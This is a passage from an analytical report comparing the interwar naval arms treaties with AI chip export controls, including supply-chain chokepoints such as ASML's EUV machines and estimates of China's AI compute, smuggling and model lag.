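Hughes's draft had gone further, with two rules that the final treaty left out. One would have barred members from buying any warships abroad. The other would have barred them from making parts of hulls, engines or guns for a new capital ship before formally authorizing the ship. This second rule could have slowed a sudden breakout, because guns and their mountings took so long to make that a country with a stockpile of them would have had a head start.

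Britain needed a new law to keep even the weaker promises, because its government had no power to stop private firms from building any warship they liked. The bill that Amery introduced in 1922 made it a crime to build, arm or deliver a warship without an Admiralty licence, with penalties of up to two years in prison and the loss of the ship. This resembles an export control, except that the Admiralty could refuse a licence only where the treaty required it to. It could not have put pressure on a foreign government by refusing to let a firm build that government a small cruiser.

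Joseph Kenworthy, an MP and former naval officer, tried to extend the licences to equipment useful only in warships. He argued that controlling ships was no use while firms could freely make shells, torpedoes and mines. The chairman would not allow a vote, because the treaty contained no such rule (Hansard (1922)). A year later Amery confirmed that no treaty prohibited building warships for foreign powers. British private yards then had only one such order, a coastal motor boat for Siam (Hansard (1923)).

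The treaty also let a member ask for a conference if changed circumstances made it feel less secure. Article XXIII let any member end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, and the treaty set no penalty for a breach or a withdrawal. In his *Address to the Senate Laying Before it a Group of Treaties Negotiated* (Harding, 1922), Harding presented the lack of compulsion as a virtue, assuring senators that the agreements did not contemplate "compulsive measures against any Power" and that keeping them was a matter of national honor. He had good reason to say so, since the Senate disliked foreign commitments and had recently kept the United States out of the League of Nations. It might well have rejected a treaty that obliged members to embargo a cheat.

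### Japan leaves

Many Japanese officers had hated the 60 percent ratio from the start. According to Costlow, on the day Japan accepted it, a senior officer, Katō Kanji, shouted in tears that war with America had begun. By the 1930s, men who thought like him had much more influence. Maurer and Maurer explain that these men did not share the navy minister's earlier fear of American shipyards, because they doubted that American politicians would pay for a large navy.

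The United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed, which encouraged them. Arms Control Wonk notes that American plans in 1936 would not have brought the navy to treaty strength until 1942.

Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty therefore expired for all five powers at the end of 1936. The others could use the two years to design ships and prepare their factories, but Britain and the United States could not lay down a battleship without breaking the treaties themselves. They spent part of that time trying to bring Japan back, but in March 1936 they and France signed the new London treaty without Japan.

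Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and three more by the end of July. The United States began its first that October, and Japan began the *Yamato* in November. Britain's attempt at restraint still left its new ships with smaller guns than the limit eventually allowed. It had ordered 14-inch guns, in line with the limit it hoped Japan would accept. When Japan did not, the limit went back to 16 inches in April 1937, but changing the guns would have delayed the ships.

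The three remaining treaty partners then had to decide how large a battleship to allow themselves. Early in 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked Japan whether it was building anything over 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to say. The three governments treated the refusal as a yes and invoked the escalator clause at the end of March. In June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons but kept the 16-inch limit on guns. The *Yamato* turned out to displace more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. It is hard to match a rival that hides what it is building, and the three governments guessed much too low.

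Neither Maurer and Maurer nor Arms Control Wonk mentions any proposal to answer Japan's withdrawal by cutting off supplies, though their accounts are short and some official may have suggested it. An embargo would have been awkward to defend, because Japan had followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure and so had not broken a promise by leaving. The United States could not legally single out Japan for an embargo until its commercial treaty with Japan lapsed in 1940, and British ministers had already rejected a ban on nickel exports. Above all, Japan could make the armor, guns and hulls itself, so an embargo would have had to cover many ordinary goods for years before it stopped a battleship from being built.

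### Did the treaties weaken the threat behind them?

Only the willingness to build backed the treaty limits, and Costlow argues that the treaties themselves made the Americans and British less willing to build. Congress was reluctant to pay for new warships in the 1920s and 1930s because it expected the next agreement to limit or scrap them. In Britain, politicians hoped for further cuts, so the Admiralty found it unwise to ask even for aircraft carriers that the treaty allowed. Costlow adds that American restraint did not lead Japan to hold back and may have tempted it into a race.

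Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation at the London conference of 1930 and became secretary of war in 1940, disagreed. He wrote in his memoirs that it was Congress and the president, with public support, who had prevented the building of warships, not the treaty.

Both sides accept that the United States built less than the treaties allowed. Stimson is surely right that no treaty forced it to do so, and the Depression gave Congress another reason to save. But Costlow's point about expectations is plausible too, because few legislators want to pay for a ship that the next conference may scrap. The argument matters less for battleships, because the treaties did forbid both the United States and Japan to build new ones until 1937. Without the treaties, Japan might have had several more modern battleships by 1941. How many more the United States would have had depends on whether Congress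 would have paid for them.

By the end of the 1930s Roosevelt had ordered a fleet far larger than Japan could match, carrying out the threat that Harding had made in private. Japan still did not return to negotiations. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper, which Costlow quotes, warned that the American navy would "surpass the naval power of our Empire after next autumn". Japan's leaders saw this as a reason to attack soon, which added to the pressure from their shrinking oil stocks. In 1922 Japan could stop the American building programme by signing a treaty, but by 1941 no such treaty was on offer.

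## Who makes the machines, chips and designs that advanced AI needs?

Japan could leave the naval treaties and build the *Yamato* because it made its own armor, guns and hulls. No country can make an advanced AI chip by itself. American firms design most of these chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes and packages most of them, and South Korean firms supply most of their fast memory. At nearly every step, a buyer could switch to a second firm but would lose some time or quality. The main exception is the EUV machine, which only ASML makes, using mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss supplies.

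### From design to data center

The table gives the leading firms' market shares. The design software figures are a forecast by the research firm TrendForce. The contract chipmaking figures come from Counterpoint Research, and the memory figures come from its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The other figures are Akimitsu's.

| Step | Leading firms | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design software (2025) | Cadence 32%, Synopsys 30%, Siemens 13% | United States, Germany |
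| AI chip design | Nvidia, about 86% | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands |
| Contract chipmaking, all types (third quarter of 2026) | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% | Taiwan, South Korea, China |
| High-bandwidth memory (second quarter of 2026) | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan |

To design a Blackwell chip, Nvidia's engineers had to arrange billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, and check that the design would work before anyone paid to make it. Three firms dominate the software for this job. SEMI, a chip industry association, says that tools engineers already use are difficult to displace. ABI Research adds that TSMC works with all three firms to certify design methods for its latest manufacturing processes, and a newcomer would need the same help. A designer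 cut off from the software could probably go on using old versions, with or without permission, but they would gradually stop working with the newest processes. Replacing the full set of tools might take five years or more.

Chip design is probably the easiest step for a new company to enter. Nvidia's main competitors are also American, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names AMD and Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with companies such as Google. Part of Nvidia's lead comes from its software, which many developers have built their programs around. But Google and Amazon, which began in advertising and bookselling, now have their own AI chips. Another rich company with good engineers could probably do the same within a few years if a manufacturer agreed to make its chips.

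TSMC makes the Blackwell chip. Its factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, prints a pattern on it with light, etches the pattern into the surface and repeats the cycle for every layer of the chip. This involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. The factory depends on other firms for its wafers and equipment. By Akimitsu's figures, five firms make 90 percent of the silicon wafers and five firms sell 70 percent of the equipment.

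TSMC's share depends heavily on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, also counts companies that manufacture their own designs, and expects TSMC to have 44 percent in 2026. Neither that figure nor Counterpoint's 75 percent covers the most advanced chips separately. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of those at 92 percent, but the number seems to come from a 2021 source. Competitors have since caught up in at least one respect. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had chips made with 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third.

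Three firms can make leading-edge chips, but Nvidia could not simply move its Blackwell design from one to another. It would have to redo much of the design work for the new manufacturer's process. Samsung also has to improve its yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, before it can win many advanced orders.

A firm starting from nothing would have a much harder time, even with permission to buy every tool. At the end of 2025 ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, more than its sales for the year, so the newcomer would have to wait for machines. It would then learn slowly, because a full production run can take months. It would probably need most of a decade to catch up.

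The finished processor is useless for AI without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, so data travels only a short distance. SK Hynix's share of the high-bandwidth memory market fell from 64 to 50 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 percent. Market concentration fell from about 4,760 to 3,910 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, where a single seller scores 10,000. An established memory maker can evidently take a good part of another's business within a year.

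Doing so would be harder in a shortage. Memory makers have already moved capacity from ordinary chips to high-bandwidth ones, and S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expected SK Hynix's prices for ordinary memory to rise 265 percent in 2026. A new firm would also have to master making ordinary memory chips before it could stack them into high-bandwidth memory. China's CXMT, founded in 2016, had 10 percent of the market for ordinary memory ten years later but does not appear in Counterpoint's figures for high-bandwidth memory.

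TSMC then joins the processor and the memory stacks in a process called CoWoS, which sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense, short wiring between them. The research group Epoch AI found that a lack of CoWoS capacity was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC has since raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng.

TSMC's 90 percent share of packaging is probably easier to erode than ASML's position in lithography, because the wiring between chips is much coarser than the wiring inside them. A competitor would not need EUV, since ASML sells a machine for packaging work that uses 365-nanometre light, the longest wavelength it offers.

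Epoch AI also estimated that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production. They could get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, but they could not get more packaging or memory this way because they were already buying nearly all of it.

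Finally, contractors build the packaged chips into servers. Marciniak, citing Nvidia's 2026 annual filing, lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet. Many other firms can do this assembly, some of them in countries near the data centers, such as Mexico.

### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a circuit pattern onto the wafer. The smallest feature it can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

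CD = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

CD is the width of the feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lenses or mirrors can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else that engineers can improve, such as the chemicals and the shape of the mask that carries the pattern.

The best machines of the older type, deep ultraviolet (DUV), use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about one-fourteenth as long, but the standard EUV machine's aperture is only 0.33. With k₁ at 0.3, the DUV machine prints features about 43 nanometres wide and the EUV machine about 12. ASML's newest model raises the aperture to 0.55, which reduces the width to about 7 nanometres.

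Chipmakers can get below 43 nanometres with the older machines by printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Each extra pass takes time and is another chance to misalign the pattern. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites an ASML estimate that a chip of the 7-nanometre generation needs 9 lithography steps with EUV and 34 without it. Chipmakers can therefore make fairly advanced chips without EUV, but more slowly, at higher cost and with lower yield.

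The machine makes its 13.5-nanometre light from molten tin, because no lamp or laser can produce enough of it directly. Tiny beads of the tin fall through a near-vacuum, 60,000 a second in current models. One laser pulse flattens each bead, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off the light and is some 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. Air and glass absorb this light, so its whole path has to be in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. If one of the mirrors were as big as Germany, its bumps would be only millimetres high, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026).

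ASML's 2010 machine produced one watt of light, enough for experiments but far too little for a factory, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. In 2018 the company reached 250 watts, which let customers print 125 wafers an hour and start volume production.

### Why nobody else makes one

Hiroo Kinoshita, at the telephone company NTT in Japan, was the first person to consider using this kind of light to make chips. He took up the idea in 1984, and when he presented an image two years later, his audience seemed unwilling to believe it. American government laboratories also pursued the idea, and when their funding ended, Intel organised a group of companies in 1997 to pay for the research.

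The group let ASML join in 1999, but the US government would not let the group license the technology to Japanese lithography makers, which led the world market at the time. VerWey quotes the group's former head, who wrote that this prevented a competitive market in EUV. The United States thus helped create the ASML monopoly that it later used against China.

The United States also gave up its chance to own that monopoly. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography machines, after a long national security review. If Washington had blocked the sale, it might not have needed to persuade the Dutch later. But Silicon Valley Group had only about 5 percent of the market and was running out of cash, so it might well have failed anyway.

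Canon and Nikon could still develop EUV on their own, with help from the Japanese government, but they lost time on other methods. Nikon tried electron beams and 157-nanometre light, which needed lenses made of a rare, brittle crystal, and abandoned both in 2005. According to Works in Progress, the two firms also kept their research to themselves, so each had to solve every problem alone. Canon gave up on EUV by 2009 and, according to VerWey, Nikon did in 2011.

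ASML nearly ran short of money too. In 2012 it sold 23 percent of its shares to Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which together committed about $6 billion. This support helped it buy Cymer, the Californian firm developing the EUV light source, for $2.5 billion. By some estimates, the industry had spent over $20 billion on EUV by 2014, five years before the first products with EUV-made chips went on sale.

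ASML set a small team to work on a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2001 and took about eighteen years to reach volume production. For most of that time there was serious doubt that the method would work, and in 2005 one conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever make a profit with it. A new commercial competitor would know that it works, but would probably still need ten years or more.

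More money would only partly help a competitor catch up with ASML, because ASML itself depends on other firms. It buys about 80 percent of its materials from them and has some 5,100 suppliers. The most important is Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes all of ASML's lenses and mirrors under an exclusive arrangement. ASML tells investors that if Zeiss stopped supplying it, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business." A competitor would therefore have to replicate Zeiss's capabilities as well as ASML's. Another German firm, Trumpf, supplies the powerful lasers, and its vice chairman has described Trumpf and ASML as virtually merged.

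Much of the knowledge needed to build lithography machines is in people's heads. An ASML engineer once told the founder of SMEE, a Chinese lithography firm, that SMEE could not copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints. The engineer had an obvious interest in discouraging a rival, but the claim fits the history of heavy armor, which the Soviet Union could not make properly in the 1930s even though the basic process was decades old. However, the armor makers of the 1890s had licensed their methods to customers around the world, whereas ASML sells its machines without sharing how to build them.

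The market is also small. ASML aims to build at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026, according to *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine* in The Decoder. That is 36 percent more than the year before, which implies about 44 in 2025. A second maker would have to recover enormous research costs from a share of a few dozen sales a year, and its first machines would almost certainly be worse than ASML's. Private investors have little reason to fund that, though a government that fears being cut off might.

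Some firms are trying to avoid the problem with a different kind of machine. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* describes a Canon machine that stamps the pattern onto the wafer like a printing press. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, has raised more than $100 million to build a competing lithography machine, according to AIChief. That is well under 1 percent of what the industry had spent on EUV by 2014. Meanwhile, the biggest chipmakers are committing further to ASML. In September 2026 Samsung and TSMC announced plans to adopt its newest model, which costs up to $400 million (Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026)).

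### How many governments have to agree?

Only EUV machines and their optics clearly have a single source. Buyers can also get older lithography machines from Canon and Nikon. TSMC is nearly the only source for packaging and for the processors in most leading AI chips, but Samsung and Intel could take over some of that work in time.

The Dutch government can stop sales of EUV machines by itself. Cutting off high-bandwidth memory would require both South Korea and the United States, and cutting off leading-edge chipmaking would also require Taiwan. Mask blanks, the polished plates that carry the circuit pattern in an EUV machine, come from two competing firms in VerWey's list of suppliers, AGC and Hoya. Both are Japanese, so having two suppliers would not help a foreign buyer if the Japanese government stopped exports.

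### Could any member of the bloc manage alone?

The United States comes closest to having the whole supply chain. It has the leading designers, most of the design software, large toolmakers such as Applied Materials, the memory maker Micron and the leading-edge chipmaker Intel. But Intel cannot make its best chips without Dutch machines, Micron supplies less than a fifth of the high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all the packaging for AI chips is Taiwanese. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all stopped selling to American firms, the United States would lose most of its supply of new AI chips within months.

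The other members have larger gaps. Taiwan and South Korea make the chips and memory, but they rely on ASML's machines and mostly American design software. Makers of advanced memory increasingly use EUV too. Japan supplies mask blanks and most of the light-sensitive chemicals for EUV, but no Japanese company makes EUV machines. The Netherlands has ASML but no leading-edge chip factory, and ASML's machines need German mirrors and American light sources. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) likewise concludes that no actor in the chain is fully autonomous.

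ASML has tried to limit its dependence on the United States. When it joined Intel's research group, it promised to buy 55 percent of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. According to Works in Progress, nobody enforced the promise, and 80 percent of ASML's spending now goes to firms in Europe and the Middle East. This makes ASML less vulnerable to American export controls, but it can't remove the American parts entirely because it develops and builds light sources in San Diego.

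The bloc also buys from China. ASML's machines contain magnets made with rare earth elements, and in 2025 China restricted exports of several of these elements, including in foreign products that contained them. It then suspended the restrictions until November 2026 as part of a trade agreement with the United States. ASML had begun preparing in early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers. Rare earths could still give China some leverage over the bloc, a kind that Japan and Italy never had over their suppliers.

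### Naval and chip inputs compared

In the table, "rivals" means the other treaty powers for the naval inputs and China for the chip inputs. The times for the chip inputs are rough estimates of how long a state would need to build its own replacement without help from the current suppliers.

| Input | Number of makers | Did rivals have their own? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armor plate | About ten firms in five countries | Yes | None |
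| Heavy guns | At least six | Yes | None |
| Battleship hulls | More than ten yards | Yes | None |
| Largest gun lathes | A few, in three countries | Some did, but Japan bought one from Germany | Probably months |
| EUV lithography machines | One | No | Ten years or more |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Three | Only less advanced | Most of a decade, longer without EUV |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three | Little or none | Several years |
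| AI chip design | Several, but Nvidia dominates | Yes, but weaker | A few years |
| Chip design software | Three main firms | Partly | Five years or more |

The Soviet Union could not make enough thick armor, so its position was more like China's. But it could look for a seller among about ten armor makers in the treaty powers and others in Germany and Czechoslovakia, whereas ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines.

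## How much have export controls held back AI in China?

Four years after the United States first restricted exports of AI chips, Chinese companies can use roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute, counting chips they smuggle in or rent abroad. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces less than 4 percent as much compute a year as Nvidia. Yet the best Chinese models seem to trail the best American ones by less than a year. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by some months, and the Chinese government has responded by trying harder to do without American chips.

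### Four years of changing rules

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, restricted a whole class of chips for all of China. The new rule also covered equipment for making advanced chips, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It set limits on how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia's A100 exceeded both.

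Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and its successor, the H100, but exchanged data more slowly. BIS restricted those too in October 2023, so Nvidia designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's legal purchases, as shown in the table. A chip's value in H100 equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's.

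| Nvidia chip | Years of legal sale to China | Chips bought | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

China thus legally bought about two and a half times as much Nvidia compute in the first year of the controls as in the two years before them. Demand for AI chips was rising fast everywhere, but the first rule clearly did little to limit purchases. The H20 is also more useful than its score suggests, because its fast memory makes it good at running finished models.

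In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and restricted high-bandwidth memory. A month later, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

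American policy on sales to China then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, and in July it lifted the restriction, but China then restricted imports of the chip, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20, and began judging each case. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American users or delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. The American government also put a 25 percent tariff on them, according to Chatham House.

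In May 2026 the United States approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled because Chinese authorities had not cleared them, according to the news site Forkast.

The latest change, in November 2026, made the rules stricter again. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires exporters to get a licence for chips they know will go to a data center that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of compute, equal to about 750 H100s. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,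 Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary considers these five countries unusually likely to pass chips on.

The January policy on the H200 still stands. Exporters can apply to sell the H200 to customers in China, but BIS presumes that it will refuse applications for faster chips. It also presumes refusal when a Chinese-owned company wants the chips for a site outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that the licence requirement for such companies dates from 2023.

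### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, added up every source of chips it could find. Its figures run to about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
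| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague separately estimated how much compute China's models would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The world total was about 20 million. Rented chips were the largest source and the hardest to count, because cloud companies do not disclose who uses their machines.

Other estimates of China's share are lower mainly because they leave more out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over 5 percent and falling at the end of 2025, but excludes smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that China ended up with about 10 percent of the AI compute made since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, and the United States with 72 percent.

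*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the gap look much smaller because it counts chips without adjusting for their speed. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of three to one. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were slower models such as the H20.

OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. That is about as much as all Chinese companies together could access.

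The controls did not cause all of this gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips in any case. Since the middle of 2025, the Chinese government has also kept out some chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell. But smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Nobody would pay that for chips that were easy to get legally, so at least some Chinese buyers want more than the controls let them have.

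### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first started from court cases and press investigations, which together allege nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch lowered this figure for allegations that may be false and raised it for undetected cases, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the trade. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Epoch ran both calculations many times with random values for every uncertain input, then combined the results, giving more weight to the first method.

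The detection rate matters most and nobody knows it. Epoch allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. ChinaTalk built on that figure, and Epoch used part of CNAS's method, so the rough agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the value for several Southeast Asian countries at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of those servers may contain no AI chips, but their average price of $350,000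 to $450,000 suggests that many do. *No Red Flags*, written by staff at a chip research firm, also reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip with its cooling and other equipment draws about 1.4 kilowatts, as an H100 does, that is about a million chips.

### What China can make itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as fast on average, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. That puts Huawei at under 4 percent of Nvidia's total, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and still estimated about 4 percent, falling to 2 percent in 2027.

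Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. This is in large part because SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy EUV machines. SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits about 224 million for Nvidia's newest chip.

Yield is a further limit. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, the share of chips without one is

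Y = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Huawei's main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. In the Ascend 950 they are about 400. Suppose, to invent a figure, that half of the smaller pieces work. Then only about 32 percent of the larger ones would, so the change gives Huawei over half again as much usable silicon from each wafer. The cost is that each chip has less silicon to calculate with.

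Memory is currently the tightest limit. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese firms can make in large quantities, and the rest will depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect. This stockpile is s in the delay formula, and Epoch expects it to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

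*Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic about Chinese memory than Epoch is. It says that the Chinese memory maker CXMT is shipping in 2026 the equivalent of what SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024, which puts CXMT one generation behind. Epoch says it is two generations behind. Even if Futurum is right, that doesn't mean CXMT can make enough memory. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

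Some of the compute counted as Chinese in ChinaTalk's table also relied on foreign components. More than half of the Chinese total comes from the 910C. Many of that chip's processors reportedly came from TSMC, and the 910C that investigators took apart had South Korean memory. Chinese production up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what the country can produce without imports.

### How far Chinese models trail

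One measure of the gap between American and Chinese models is how much later a Chinese model matches an American model's score. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, this lag averaged about seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to fourteen months.

Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the gap could be up to nine months. He pointed to the export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Nine months is slightly longer than the earlier average but well within the earlier range, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change. Comparing released models also leaves out whatever developers on either side have not released.

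Chinese models lag American ones by less than the difference in compute would suggest. The United States has about five times as much AI compute as Chinese companies can use. With training compute doubling every six months, a fivefold difference corresponds to about 14 months of growth (6 × log₂ 5). Chinese developers seem to have closed roughly half of that gap. The comparison is crude because no developer trains a model on a whole country's chips, and American companies use many of theirs to serve customers.

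### Does the compute gap still bind?

Epoch AI and the Council on Foreign Relations expect Huawei's chips to remain behind Nvidia's, because Huawei has to improve its chips without the best manufacturing machines while Nvidia keeps improving its own. They do not expect faster memory production in China to close the gap before 2030. Software is another obstacle. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the models it counted as developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for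 training for at least the next few years.

Chatham House argues that this view of AI is outdated. Developers can improve models through better algorithms and more careful use of memory, and DeepSeek released a high-performing model far more cheaply than its American competitors. But DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying that release, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to get around the first rule. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence that the rule was badly written than that Chinese developers can succeed without American chips.

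Efficient algorithms also help whoever has more chips. If DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the compute needed for a given result, OpenAI can use it too, and the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. China gains on the United States only if its developers find such methods and Americans are slow to adopt them, or if extra compute stops making models much better.

CSIS raises a stronger objection, that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading developer to keep up. When it wrote, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, and China could match that. But the requirement keeps growing, and CSIS itself expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has just 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee.

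Chinese production is growing too. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch finds that Huawei's chips compare less badly with Nvidia's once price is taken into account. If an Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and about the same memory speed per dollar. So a Chinese developer with enough money and electricity could make up for slow chips by buying more of them, if Huawei could produce enough.

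The compute gap probably still holds China back, though less than the ratio of Chinese to American chips implies. The coming year should provide a better test, because the memory stockpile is running out just as the new rule restricts rentals. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that America's lead in compute in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold if the US strictly enforced the limits on rented and smuggled chips and cancelled the H200 licences. About half of the compute China would otherwise have that year therefore depends on rented chips, smuggled chips and licensed H200s. If China loses all three and its models still trail by only seven or eight months, compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe. If the lag grew to fifteen months, that would suggest the supporters are right, although the separate crackdown on distillation could also be responsible.

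Better data on training would help separate the explanations. If Chinese models reach the same scores as American ones with much less compute, their developers are more efficient. If the models use about as much compute, the developers are finding a way to get the chips. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips with Chinese memory would be strong evidence that domestic production has begun to replace imports. The grey-market price is also useful evidence, since it should fall towards the official price if chips stop being scarce.

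### Slowing, stopping and persuading

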